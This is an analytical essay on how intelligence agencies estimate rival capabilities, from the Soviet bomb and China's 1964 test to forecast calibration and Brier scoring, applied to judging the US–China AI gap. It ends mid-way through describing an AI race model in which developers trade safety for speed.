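McNamara argued in 1967 that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it". If a country prepares for missiles that never come, it wastes money, but if it fails to prepare for missiles that do come, it may not survive. This is a strong argument about what to build, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate. Let O be the cost of preparing needlessly, U the cost of being caught unprepared and p the probability of the threat. Preparing is worthwhile when

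p > O ÷ (O + U)

If being caught unprepared would be 19 times as bad as preparing needlessly, a 5% chance that a rival has a capability is enough to justify preparing for it. A government can therefore sensibly prepare for a capability that its analysts call "very unlikely." If the analysts have already raised their estimate to be safe, officials who add their own margin will unknowingly count the same caution twice.

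The argument also assumes that preparing costs little compared with the harm of being caught unprepared. That was roughly true of the response to Japan. The British and American programmes cost far less than a weapons build-up, and they trained researchers and funded work on parallel computing that was useful whatever Japan did. Sputnik likewise led to more funding for science and students.

This was less true of the missile gap, because the Soviet Union could respond. Soviet leaders made large sacrifices in the 1960s to match or exceed American missile numbers, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, so some of the weapons the United States bought for safety probably led to a larger Soviet threat. McNamara conceded in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. An exaggerated estimate does not always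 force a government to act, though. President Eisenhower had an aide find out how the bomber gap had vanished, and this made him more willing to resist the alarm about missiles.

The argument fails for Iraq, because the precaution was a war. More than 4,400 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis had died by the end of 2011. Waiting would have done much less harm, since United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were finding no stockpiles.

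Overestimates also make governments less credible when they later give an accurate warning. In August 2013 British intelligence correctly judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons near Damascus. The House of Commons voted against military action after a debate in which members repeatedly brought up Iraq.

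## Past underestimates of rival technology

On 24 August 1949 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union exploded one five days later. American intelligence agencies also underestimated how soon China would test a bomb, how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s and how large its biological weapons programme was.

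### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor forecast that the Soviet Union would probably produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. The analysts had little evidence and called such estimates "at best educated guesswork". By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as "the earliest possible date" and mid-1953 as "the most probable date". Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, points out that the forecasts had become more precise and less accurate.

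The pair of dates probably reflects how the analysts worked. Many of them came from the American bomb project, where engineers worked out the minimum time for a task and then the likely delay, according to one analyst's memoir released by the CIA. But officials needed to know the chance of a Soviet bomb within a given period, such as the next year, and they could not get that from either date. Even the most probable date can be unlikely if the other possible dates span several years. "The earliest possible date" also implies that there was no chance of a bomb before mid-1950.

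The underestimate came mainly from misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union had to use ore with as little as 1% or 2%. Washington and London had bought up other sources, and analysts assumed that export controls were preventing the Soviet Union from getting equipment. They took their figures for Soviet ore from pre-war geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

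The analysts had good indirect evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had started making very pure calcium. It was soon shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was to extract uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The analysts calculated that the calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But they knew of far too little Soviet ore to support that output, and they trusted the ore figures over the calcium evidence.

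In June 1947 they also worked out a worst case. They assumed that the Soviet Union had only a small experimental reactor, as the United States had in December 1942, and would now advance at the American pace. The first American test came 31 months after that reactor started, so the earliest Soviet test would be in January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit".

Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, but the American pace was about right. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts' worst-case date was wrong by about four months because they had the starting date wrong, while their most probable date was wrong by almost four years.

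Soviet spies in the American bomb project also helped. Until at least 1950, the CIA did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from them. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that collects declassified documents, estimates that they saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Taking two years off the estimated date of mid-1953 gives mid-1951, so espionage explains at most about half of the error.

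American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949. The CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating Soviet progress. But the agency's director maintained, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. The following year the CIA closed the office responsible and set up the one that Sherman Kent later ran.

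The next estimates were too high. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff quotes a CIA memorandum from August 1950 that credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs it could use against the United States. The Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

### China's first test

In August 1964 American satellites photographed a 325-foot tower near Lop Nor, in western China, with bunkers under construction around it. US intelligence agencies concluded that the site was for nuclear testing and could be ready in about two months. Yet their special estimate of 26 August, *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (CIA, 1964), judged that "on balance" China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October.

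The agencies had judged the site correctly but not the bomb's explosive material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which is made in an enrichment plant. The only Chinese reactor they had found that could make plutonium was at Pao-t'ou (now written Baotou), and they thought it had started between late 1963 and early 1964. They estimated that a device would take at least another 18 months and concluded that China could not test one before mid-1965.

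*Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) recorded that China had used uranium in its first test, in 1964. The uranium came from an enrichment plant at Lanchou (Lanzhou) that had been producing weapons-grade material since January, though the August estimate had described the plant as incomplete. Expecting plutonium was natural, since the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all used it in their first tests.

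The agencies noticed that their evidence conflicted. They called it "incongruous" to prepare a site with no device nearly ready, but attributed this to China's uneven progress on other projects and the remoteness of Lop Nor. They admitted that the evidence did not allow a "very confident" estimate and that a test that year could not be "ruled out". In ICD 203's terms, this is roughly "unlikely" with low confidence. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so the test does not show that the agencies chose the wrong word.

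On 15 September President Johnson and his advisers decided against attacking Chinese nuclear sites to prevent a test. Two weeks later Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that China might explode a device "in the near future", according to *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China*, a retelling of the day's news. He added that a first device did not mean a stockpile. The test was therefore much less of a shock than the Soviet one had been.

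### How to state an assumption

The August estimate concluded on its first page that "the weight of available evidence" indicated too little material for a test. It disclosed only later that this conclusion was based on a single reactor. The agencies considered the possibility of a second, hidden reactor and of a foreign supplier, but they said little about the uranium route beyond noting that they had found no working enrichment plant.

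Had they followed ICD 203's later rule on assumptions, and used only what they knew in August 1964, the agencies could have written:

> We judge it unlikely that China will test a nuclear device before the end of 1964. We have low confidence in this judgment. It assumes that the device will use plutonium from the Pao-t'ou reactor, the only one we have found. If China uses enriched uranium, or has another reactor, it will probably test as soon as the site is ready, which could be in October. Evidence that the Lanchou plant is operating would change our view.

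The likelihood is no different, but an official who read this would have known to prepare for October and to ask about Lanchou.

A judgment that export controls will keep Chinese AI behind depends on similar assumptions, for example that Chinese companies can't rent enough American chips abroad. But analysts may not notice an assumption that everyone shares. A CIA article on scoring estimates includes a hypothetical sentence from 1958 that begins by assuming relations between China and the Soviet Union would not change. The two countries soon fell out, but according to the article, probably no one would have seriously questioned that assumption in 1958.

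### The Soviet missile build-up

After the missile gap turned out to be imaginary, the agencies began to underestimate how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have. The table compares some of the forecasts Garthoff collected with the number of launchers the Soviet Union later had.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Range | Actual | Excess over top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
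| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 | 23% |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 | 96% |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 | 71% |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 | 60% |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 | 33% |

The short-term forecasts in these estimates were accurate, because analysts could see launchers under construction in satellite images. For later years, they had to guess how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted. They assumed Moscow would settle for enough to deter an attack rather than try to match the United States. A lull in construction seemed to support this. The CIA (1964) reported that some missile programmes had ended in 1962 and 1963, followed by a pause in growth. But the Soviet Union was about to deploy better missiles in much larger numbers. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, forecast only 600 to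 900 for mid-1970.

In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the popular view that exaggerated American estimates were driving the arms race. He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given Congress with what the Soviet Union deployed. In 42 cases, the number deployed was above the top of the forecast range.

This is strong evidence that the forecasts were too low, but weaker evidence than 42 independent mistakes would be. The secretaries made new forecasts every year, often for the same future years and based on the same belief about Soviet aims, so one wrong belief could have produced many of the misses.

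The Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) contains two letters about Wohlstetter's articles. Gregory Jones, who had worked with Wohlstetter, wrote that the articles supplied facts for a better-informed policy and did not oppose arms control. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had argued with Wohlstetter in the 1970s, accused Wohlstetter of picking measures that suited his case. Wohlstetter had counted missiles but left out their accuracy and multiple warheads, which American officials regularly overestimated.

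A 1989 CIA review, which Garthoff reprinted, supports both sides. It confirmed that the estimates of the mid-1960s missed the build-up, but found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 substantially exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. In 1975, for example, the agencies expected it to replace over 90% of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60%. One reason was that analysts had based their forecasts on the rapid deployments of the late 1960s.

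In the 1970s many officials also feared a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the window never existed, because Soviet missiles were much less capable than the United States had estimated.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people.

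In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible, but in the 1980s Washington formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. It had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for attacks in Southeast Asia. Scientists who examined samples found that much of the yellow rain was bee droppings, which made the better-founded accusation about Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss.

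Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with the Soviet government, probably to avoid weakening its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme.

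The public therefore heard little about the largest of these surprises at the time. The missile build-up did not come as a surprise on a single day either, but resentment at the low forecasts grew and helped to produce Team B in 1976. The Soviet atomic test caused the greatest shock because it was a single public event, like the release of Kimi K3, and because officials had expected years of warning. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb four months after announcing the test.

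### Whether better wording would have helped

Analysts often learn to avoid *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that a rival will do what their own country would do. That assumption misled them about China's plutonium, but it gave a good worst case for the Soviet bomb, and more of it would have improved the missile forecasts. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why analysts who knew that the United States had chosen more than 1,000 missiles for deterrence thought a few hundred would satisfy Moscow. Better wording won't help analysts predict a rival's choice, but they can tell readers which choice they are assuming.

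Missing evidence calls mainly for better collection. More careful wording would not have revealed the uranium in the Urals, though "the ore we know of" would have been more honest than an estimate of Soviet reserves. In 1964 the agencies were open about the limits of their evidence, disclosing that they had photographed only about half of the places in China suitable for a reactor. If they had given a hidden reactor even odds beforehand and had a 50% chance of spotting one, finding none would have lowered the probability only to about 33%, which fits their word, "unlikely". The Soviet biological programme was harder to assess, because a vaccine factory and an anthrax factory can look the same from above, and only someone inside could tell analysts how large the programme was.

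The Bitterfeld case differs from the earlier ones because the collectors had done their job. The analysts needed to ask why two good sources disagreed, and a rule like ICD 203's on alternative explanations might have made them ask.

Neither remedy is enough when analysts overcorrect for an earlier mistake, since a rival may not yet have decided how much to build. From 1970 the agencies replaced their single range for Soviet missiles with several projections, each based on different assumptions. According to a 1976 CIA review, this had made the task easier. Garthoff thought the first set, which ran from 1,350 to 2,100 missiles, was too broad to be of much use. The eventual figure of 1,601 did fall within that range. Such projections would be more useful if analysts also stated how likely each one was and what evidence would show that it was coming true.

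Better counter-espionage could have revealed the Soviet short cut to the bomb before the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in January 1950 to passing designs to Moscow. More explicit wording might have helped a little. If the CIA had written "we assume that the Soviet Union has not obtained American designs", someone might have asked how it knew. Given the evidence of distillation, the same question applies to any estimate of Chinese AI based on the assumption that companies are working unaided.

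### Is there a bias in one direction?

Wohlstetter's tally suggests that the agencies tended to underestimate the Soviet Union, while Garthoff judges that from the mid-1970s they generally overstated the threat. The February 1960 estimate contained both errors. It forecast far too many Soviet intercontinental launchers, but it expected the medium-range force to level off at 250 launchers, and that force grew to 709. Americans worried most about missiles that could reach the United States and assumed that Moscow cared most about them too.

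Famous cases are a poor basis for deciding whether underestimates or overestimates are more common, because estimates become famous when a rival surprises everyone or a government acts on a threat that isn't there. Garthoff lists many other mistakes from the 1950s. The agencies underestimated the number of Soviet medium bombers and soldiers, overestimated the number of submarines and all-weather fighters, and expected an aircraft carrier force that the Soviet Union did not build. Few people remember these errors, because they had little effect on policy.

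Suppose an agency overestimates a rival 50 times and underestimates it 50 times. If one in five underestimates becomes famous but only one in ten overestimates does, historians will remember ten underestimates and five overestimates, and may see a bias that doesn't exist. These proportions are invented, and overestimates could just as easily be the more famous errors. The Iraq war, fought over weapons that did not exist, is hard to forget.

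A fairer test starts with a complete list of forecasts. The CIA's 1989 review took the 17 Soviet weapon systems whose entry into service the agencies had predicted since 1970. They were right about six, too early on ten and too late on one. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to one would be

2 × (11 + 1) ÷ 2¹¹ ≈ 0.01

The agencies were probably biased towards expecting Soviet weapons too soon, though the errors may share causes, such as arms control limits that slowed several programmes at once. The 1960s missile forecasts were too low, and an analyst who corrected for this in the 1970s by raising every estimate would have made the later errors worse.

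## Checking whether estimates are calibrated

The CIA's review of its Soviet weapon forecasts came out in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved. An agency that wants to correct a bias while the rival still matters has to score its forecasts as outcomes become known.

### Keeping score

Someone in the office records each judgment with its probability, a closing date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. After the closing date, a scorer marks the judgment 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't. The scorer then groups the judgments by probability band and calculates the share in each band that came true. If the estimates are calibrated, between 55% and 80% of the judgments called "likely" should have come true.

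The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, turns the whole record into one number:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. That forecast would have scored 0.16 if he had lost it, but he stayed, so it scored 0.36. A 99% forecast would have scored 0.98, because squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

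### Ten invented judgments

Suppose two analysts, Ames and Boyd, give probabilities for the same ten statements at the start of a year. Everything in the table is invented.

| Statement | Closing date | Ames | Boyd | Came true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company releases an open-weight model above a set index score | 31 March | 99% | 60% | Yes |
| A Chinese model completes a simulated network attack in most runs | 31 March | 99% | 60% | Yes |
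| Huawei ships more AI chips in the half-year than a year earlier | 30 June | 99% | 60% | Yes |
| Washington blacklists another Chinese AI company | 30 June | 99% | 60% | Yes |
| The best Chinese model trails the best American one by over 90 days | 30 September | 99% | 60% | No |
| A leading Chinese company cuts its prices | 31 December | 99% | 60% | Yes |
| A Chinese model leads the index | 31 March | 1% | 40% | No |
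| Beijing forbids companies to publish model weights | 30 June | 1% | 40% | No |
| A leading Chinese company stops publishing weights by choice | 30 September | 1% | 40% | Yes |
| A Chinese chipmaker outsells Nvidia worldwide | 31 December | 1% | 40% | No |

Ames and Boyd each favored the correct outcome on eight of ten statements. Ames's penalty was almost zero on each of the eight hits but 0.98 on each of the two misses, for an average of 0.196. Boyd's was 0.16 on each hit and 0.36 on each miss, for an average of 0.200. These averages are so close that a reader couldn't tell from them alone that Ames was overconfident and Boyd underconfident.

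Five of the first six statements came true, or 83%. Ames had given them a 99% chance and Boyd only 60%. One of the last four came true, or 25%, where Ames had said 1% and Boyd 40%. Ames was overconfident, and Boyd was too cautious, giving a Chinese chipmaker a 40% chance of outselling Nvidia, for example. An analyst who said 80% for each of the first six statements and 20% for each of the last four would have scored 0.16.

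Ten judgments are enough to show that Ames's probabilities were wrong, but not that Boyd's were. If Ames's probabilities had been right, the chance of two or more misses in ten would have been about 0.4%. If Boyd's had been right, the chance of eight or more hits would have been 17%, so Boyd may simply have been lucky. With thirty judgments and the same success rate, that chance would fall to about 2%, which would be enough to show that Boyd's probabilities were wrong too. These calculations assume that the statements are independent, but one surprise release from a Chinese laboratory could make several of them wrong at once.

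### A Canadian unit that kept count

Intelligence services seldom keep records of how their estimates turned out. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that many analysts resist giving numbers and that managers may be nervous about the results. Barnes got Canadian analysts to add scores out of ten to their forecasts, and the paper compares those scores with what happened.

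Between March 2005 and December 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa put the scores in internal versions of their reports, and their managers reviewed them. Two experts from outside the division later established what had happened. This produced 1,514 forecasts with both a number and a clear outcome.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, and their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Someone who knew only how often the forecast events happened, and gave that percentage every time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts were underconfident, most of all on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. A simple correction, which turned their 75% into 90% and their 90% into certainty, cut the typical gap between stated probability and outcome from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

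These results slightly overstate the analysts' accuracy. The experts couldn't determine the outcome of about 20% of the numbered forecasts, usually because the analysts had worded them too loosely. Giving those forecasts partial credit worsens the Brier score to 0.090, which is still very good. Mandel and Barnes also tested their correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, and they advised other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

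A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored the 2,013 forecasts, out of 3,622, whose probability words could be turned into numbers. Again, the analysts were well calibrated but too cautious.

### Officials who were too sure

Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite fault in a much larger group. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries who were attending four defence colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

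Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

They also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. An official who asks only "How likely is it that China has a secret model ahead of ours?" will therefore probably get an estimate that is too high. It would help to also ask a second analyst how likely it is that America's best private model is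 ahead of China's.

A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been before they answered the survey. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but 0.274 is still worse than the score from answering 50% to every question. The officials took only one survey, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted.

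### Why the results differ

The Canadian analysts wrote about a region they knew, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager, whereas Friedman's officials answered general questions quickly and alone, with little at stake. Friedman describes their answers as intuitions, not as a sample of real assessments.

The questions differed too. Canadian analysts chose what to forecast and how to phrase it, and the scoring left out forecasts that had proved too vague. Friedman wrote questions with clear answers, and the officials had to answer them as written. People are usually most overconfident on hard questions, but the Canadians were more cautious on their harder forecasts. The follow-up found no support for the idea that easy topics explained their success.

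Nicholas Miller's study, which Friedman summarises, is closer to the problem of judging a rival's AI. Miller scored 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from American National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. AI estimates go through similar review, but the subject is so new that analysts have had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Their early estimates seem more likely to be overconfident than underconfident, though the evidence for that is one study of a different technology. A politician who comments on a new Chinese model the day after its release is in much the same position as Friedman's officials.

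### What made forecasters better

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, ran forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015 on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. A University of Pennsylvania team called the Good Judgment Project won using volunteer forecasters. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour's training in probability, including how to base a first estimate on how often similar events happen. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups probably come from the training and teamwork.

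*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) analysed two years of the project, with 743 people and more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Training, teamwork, intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness and frequent updating all helped. Teams did about 10% better than individuals, according to *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* in Pharmacy Times.

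Across all four years, Friedman and colleagues report average Brier scores of 0.189 for untrained people working alone and 0.136 for trained people in groups, which is 28% lower. The project's "superforecasters", the top 2% each year, averaged 0.093. Much of their advantage comes from selection rather than anything the project taught them, but they generally stayed ahead in later years, so it wasn't just luck. The project also pooled everyone's forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts.

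Good general forecasters can still be poor at forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in a 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Forecasters did better in a 2025 survey that covered a shorter period. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on companies' revenue.

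An agency could also ask AI models for forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) found that professional human forecasters still beat AI bots in a tournament of 297 scored questions in early 2026. But developers have released much stronger models since.

### What rounding to words costs

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 of the project's forecasts to measure how much accuracy is lost when analysts replace numbers with words. They rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, so that anything from 55% to 80% became 67.5%, and recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

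| What replaces the number | Grades | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's probability terms | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| High, moderate or low confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| Verbs such as "we judge" | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

The largest percentages look worse than they are because superforecasters' scores were often close to zero. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three grades, multiplies the score by almost 300, but only to 0.028.

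Most analysts lose very little accuracy by using ICD 203's terms, but giving a confidence level or a bare "we judge" instead of a likelihood loses a good deal. This comparison assumes that readers know the scale and take each word to mean the middle of its range, which they often don't. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average, so the result may not hold for a judgment about 2030.

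### Whether anyone can score AI assessments

When Kimi K3 appeared, Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected so strong a Chinese model until early 2027. To count that as a missed forecast, a scorer would need to know who those analysts were, how sure they had been and what "as powerful as Fable" meant. The definition matters because K3 did much better on office work than in mathematics.

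An assessment can use probability words and still be almost impossible to score. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that China was "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States on its desired timeline, but it is unclear how long a lead must last to count as sustained. The company also judged that Chinese generative models "likely lag" American ones by about three to six months. This estimate is easier to score because it has a likelihood, a figure and a date, and lacks only an agreed index for measuring the lag. On Epoch AI's index, the lag had never been under four months since 2023, so the part of the range below four months would already be wrong.

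Whether a forecast proves correct can depend on the measure used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. A 2025 forecast that the gap would close by then would have been right by that measure but wrong if the gap were counted in months. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by naming the index in advance, as the corrected draft on K3 does.

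A missing probability is harder to fix afterwards. Researchers sometimes ask readers what probability a report implies and score that number instead. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on one such study, found that the readers' numbers were strongly correlated with their own forecasts, so the method may partly score those forecasts. It is better to get the number from the analysts when they make the judgment. They needn't publish it, and the Canadians left theirs out of the finished reports. According to the university paper that ODNI released, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried something similar in 1976, giving a percentage for each judgment and a letter for confidence in the sources, but dropped the experiment.

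A scorer can treat an unqualified statement as at least 95% likely, since most readers take it that way. Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025 would then receive a penalty of at least 0.90, unless it covered only chips made entirely in China.

The frontier also moves, so "China will catch up" has no fixed target. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming an absolute score. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027, which is roughly the level scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview. That forecast can be checked whatever American companies release in the meantime. It doesn't measure the gap between Chinese and American models, so an agency that cares about the gap should also forecast how far Chinese models will lag on a given date.

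A good warning can look wrong because people acted on it. If the agencies warn that distillation will help Chinese companies catch up, American companies may block the traffic and the gap may stay open. This problem doesn't affect judgments about the present, such as how K3 compared with its rivals in July. Analysts can add a condition to a forecast, such as "if American companies do not cut off the traffic", and the scorer can set the forecast aside if the condition fails. Analysts have to write the condition beforehand, or they could use it to excuse any miss.

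The hardest problem is probably the small number of judgments. If a perfectly calibrated agency called twenty things 70% likely, anywhere from about 10 to 18 of them could easily come true. At five judgments a year, collecting those twenty would take four years. Analysts can collect judgments faster by splitting a broad question into smaller ones about cyber tests, chip shipments and index scores, but judgments on related questions tend to be right or wrong together, so each one provides less evidence.

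### Who has scored forecasts of the gap

Nobody seems to have published a scored set of probability forecasts of the US–China AI gap. The closest thing is in the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists a 2025 prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The editors counted it as correct because K3 took first place on Arena's web-development leaderboard in July, but added that this was not an overall lead.

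The same event would not count under another rule. Traders on the betting site Polymarket gave an 8% chance in May that a Chinese company would own the top model on Arena's overall text leaderboard at some point before the end of 2026, according to Struct's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31*. A similar market gave a 12% chance in June, according to Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*. These questions have an exact measure and date, but the first had only 140 traders, and one or two results are weak evidence of anyone's calibration.

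The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The editors attach no probabilities, so a hit rate of 48% could be excellent or poor depending on how sure they were. Their analysis of the misses is more useful, and it found that the most common problem was timing. For example, in 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an open part of the US–China trade war within a year, but this happened by 2022. Analysts could give probabilities for several dates, which would show whether they were wrong about the event or only about the year.

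Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how long China would take to match the first Western model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, about five times as many as GPT-4. The median of 14 forecasters was 11.6 months. Forecasting closed in January 2025, but Metaculus has not yet declared an outcome and is not scheduled to do so until 2030. Companies often keep their training computation secret, so it is a poor measure for checking forecasts.

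### A checklist for overseers

The 2004 law requires reviewers to check how well agencies' reports express uncertainty, but a report can pass that check and still be wrong. A congressional committee or inspector general with access to an agency's classified AI estimates could also ask these questions.

1. Did the analysts record a probability for each judgment before anyone knew the outcome? The overseer should ask to see the dated entries.
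2. Did they fix the measure, the closing date and the treatment of borderline results? Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with a range of 148.8 to 157.2, so anyone forecasting whether a model will pass 150 has to specify which figure counts.
3. Did someone outside the drafting office decide the outcomes?
4. How many judgments were too vague to score? The Canadian figure was about 20% of numbered forecasts, in a unit that was trying to be specific.
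5. Did the analysts rate nearly all their judgments "moderate"?
6. What happened in each probability band, and how many judgments were in it? With fewer than about twenty, only gross overconfidence will show.
7. Did the agency beat a lazy forecast? Answering 50% scores 0.25, but a tougher rival is someone who always predicts that the lag will be the same as last year.
8. Did the misses lean one way? An agency that keeps finding China further ahead than expected has a different problem from one that misses equally in both directions.
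9. Which forecasts did the agency set aside because policy had changed, and had the analysts written that condition down beforehand?
10. Did the analysts see their own scores, and did they do better the following year?

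## How an estimate can speed up a race or invite complacency

Even a well-calibrated agency can leave an official unable to decide. Suppose a president is considering whether to let a company cut safety testing of a new model from twelve weeks to four. She thinks losing the lead to a Chinese company would be twice as bad as cutting the tests unnecessarily, so she will shorten them only if the chance that a Chinese company is within three months of matching the model exceeds one in three. Her analysts tell her this is "unlikely", which could mean a chance above or below one in three.

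In ICD 203, "unlikely" covers 20–45%, which includes her threshold of one in three. An analyst who privately puts the probability at 22% and one who puts it at 44% would both write "unlikely", although she should keep the full tests in the first case and shorten them in the second. The British range for "unlikely" is narrower, at 25–35%, but it also includes her threshold. A confidence level wouldn't help, because it doesn't show which side of the threshold the analysts' estimate is on. She will probably read "unlikely" in whichever way supports what she already wanted to do.

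Her choice also affects the rival's. If Beijing learns that American companies are testing less, Chinese companies may do the same.

### Race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race as *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

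A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The *enmity*, *e*, runs from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, the teams' capabilities are close together and cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway. These balance when

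s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability *x*, and chooses

s = x ÷ (e × n − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful and weak teams gamble.

In the third case everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake by cutting its own to just under *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

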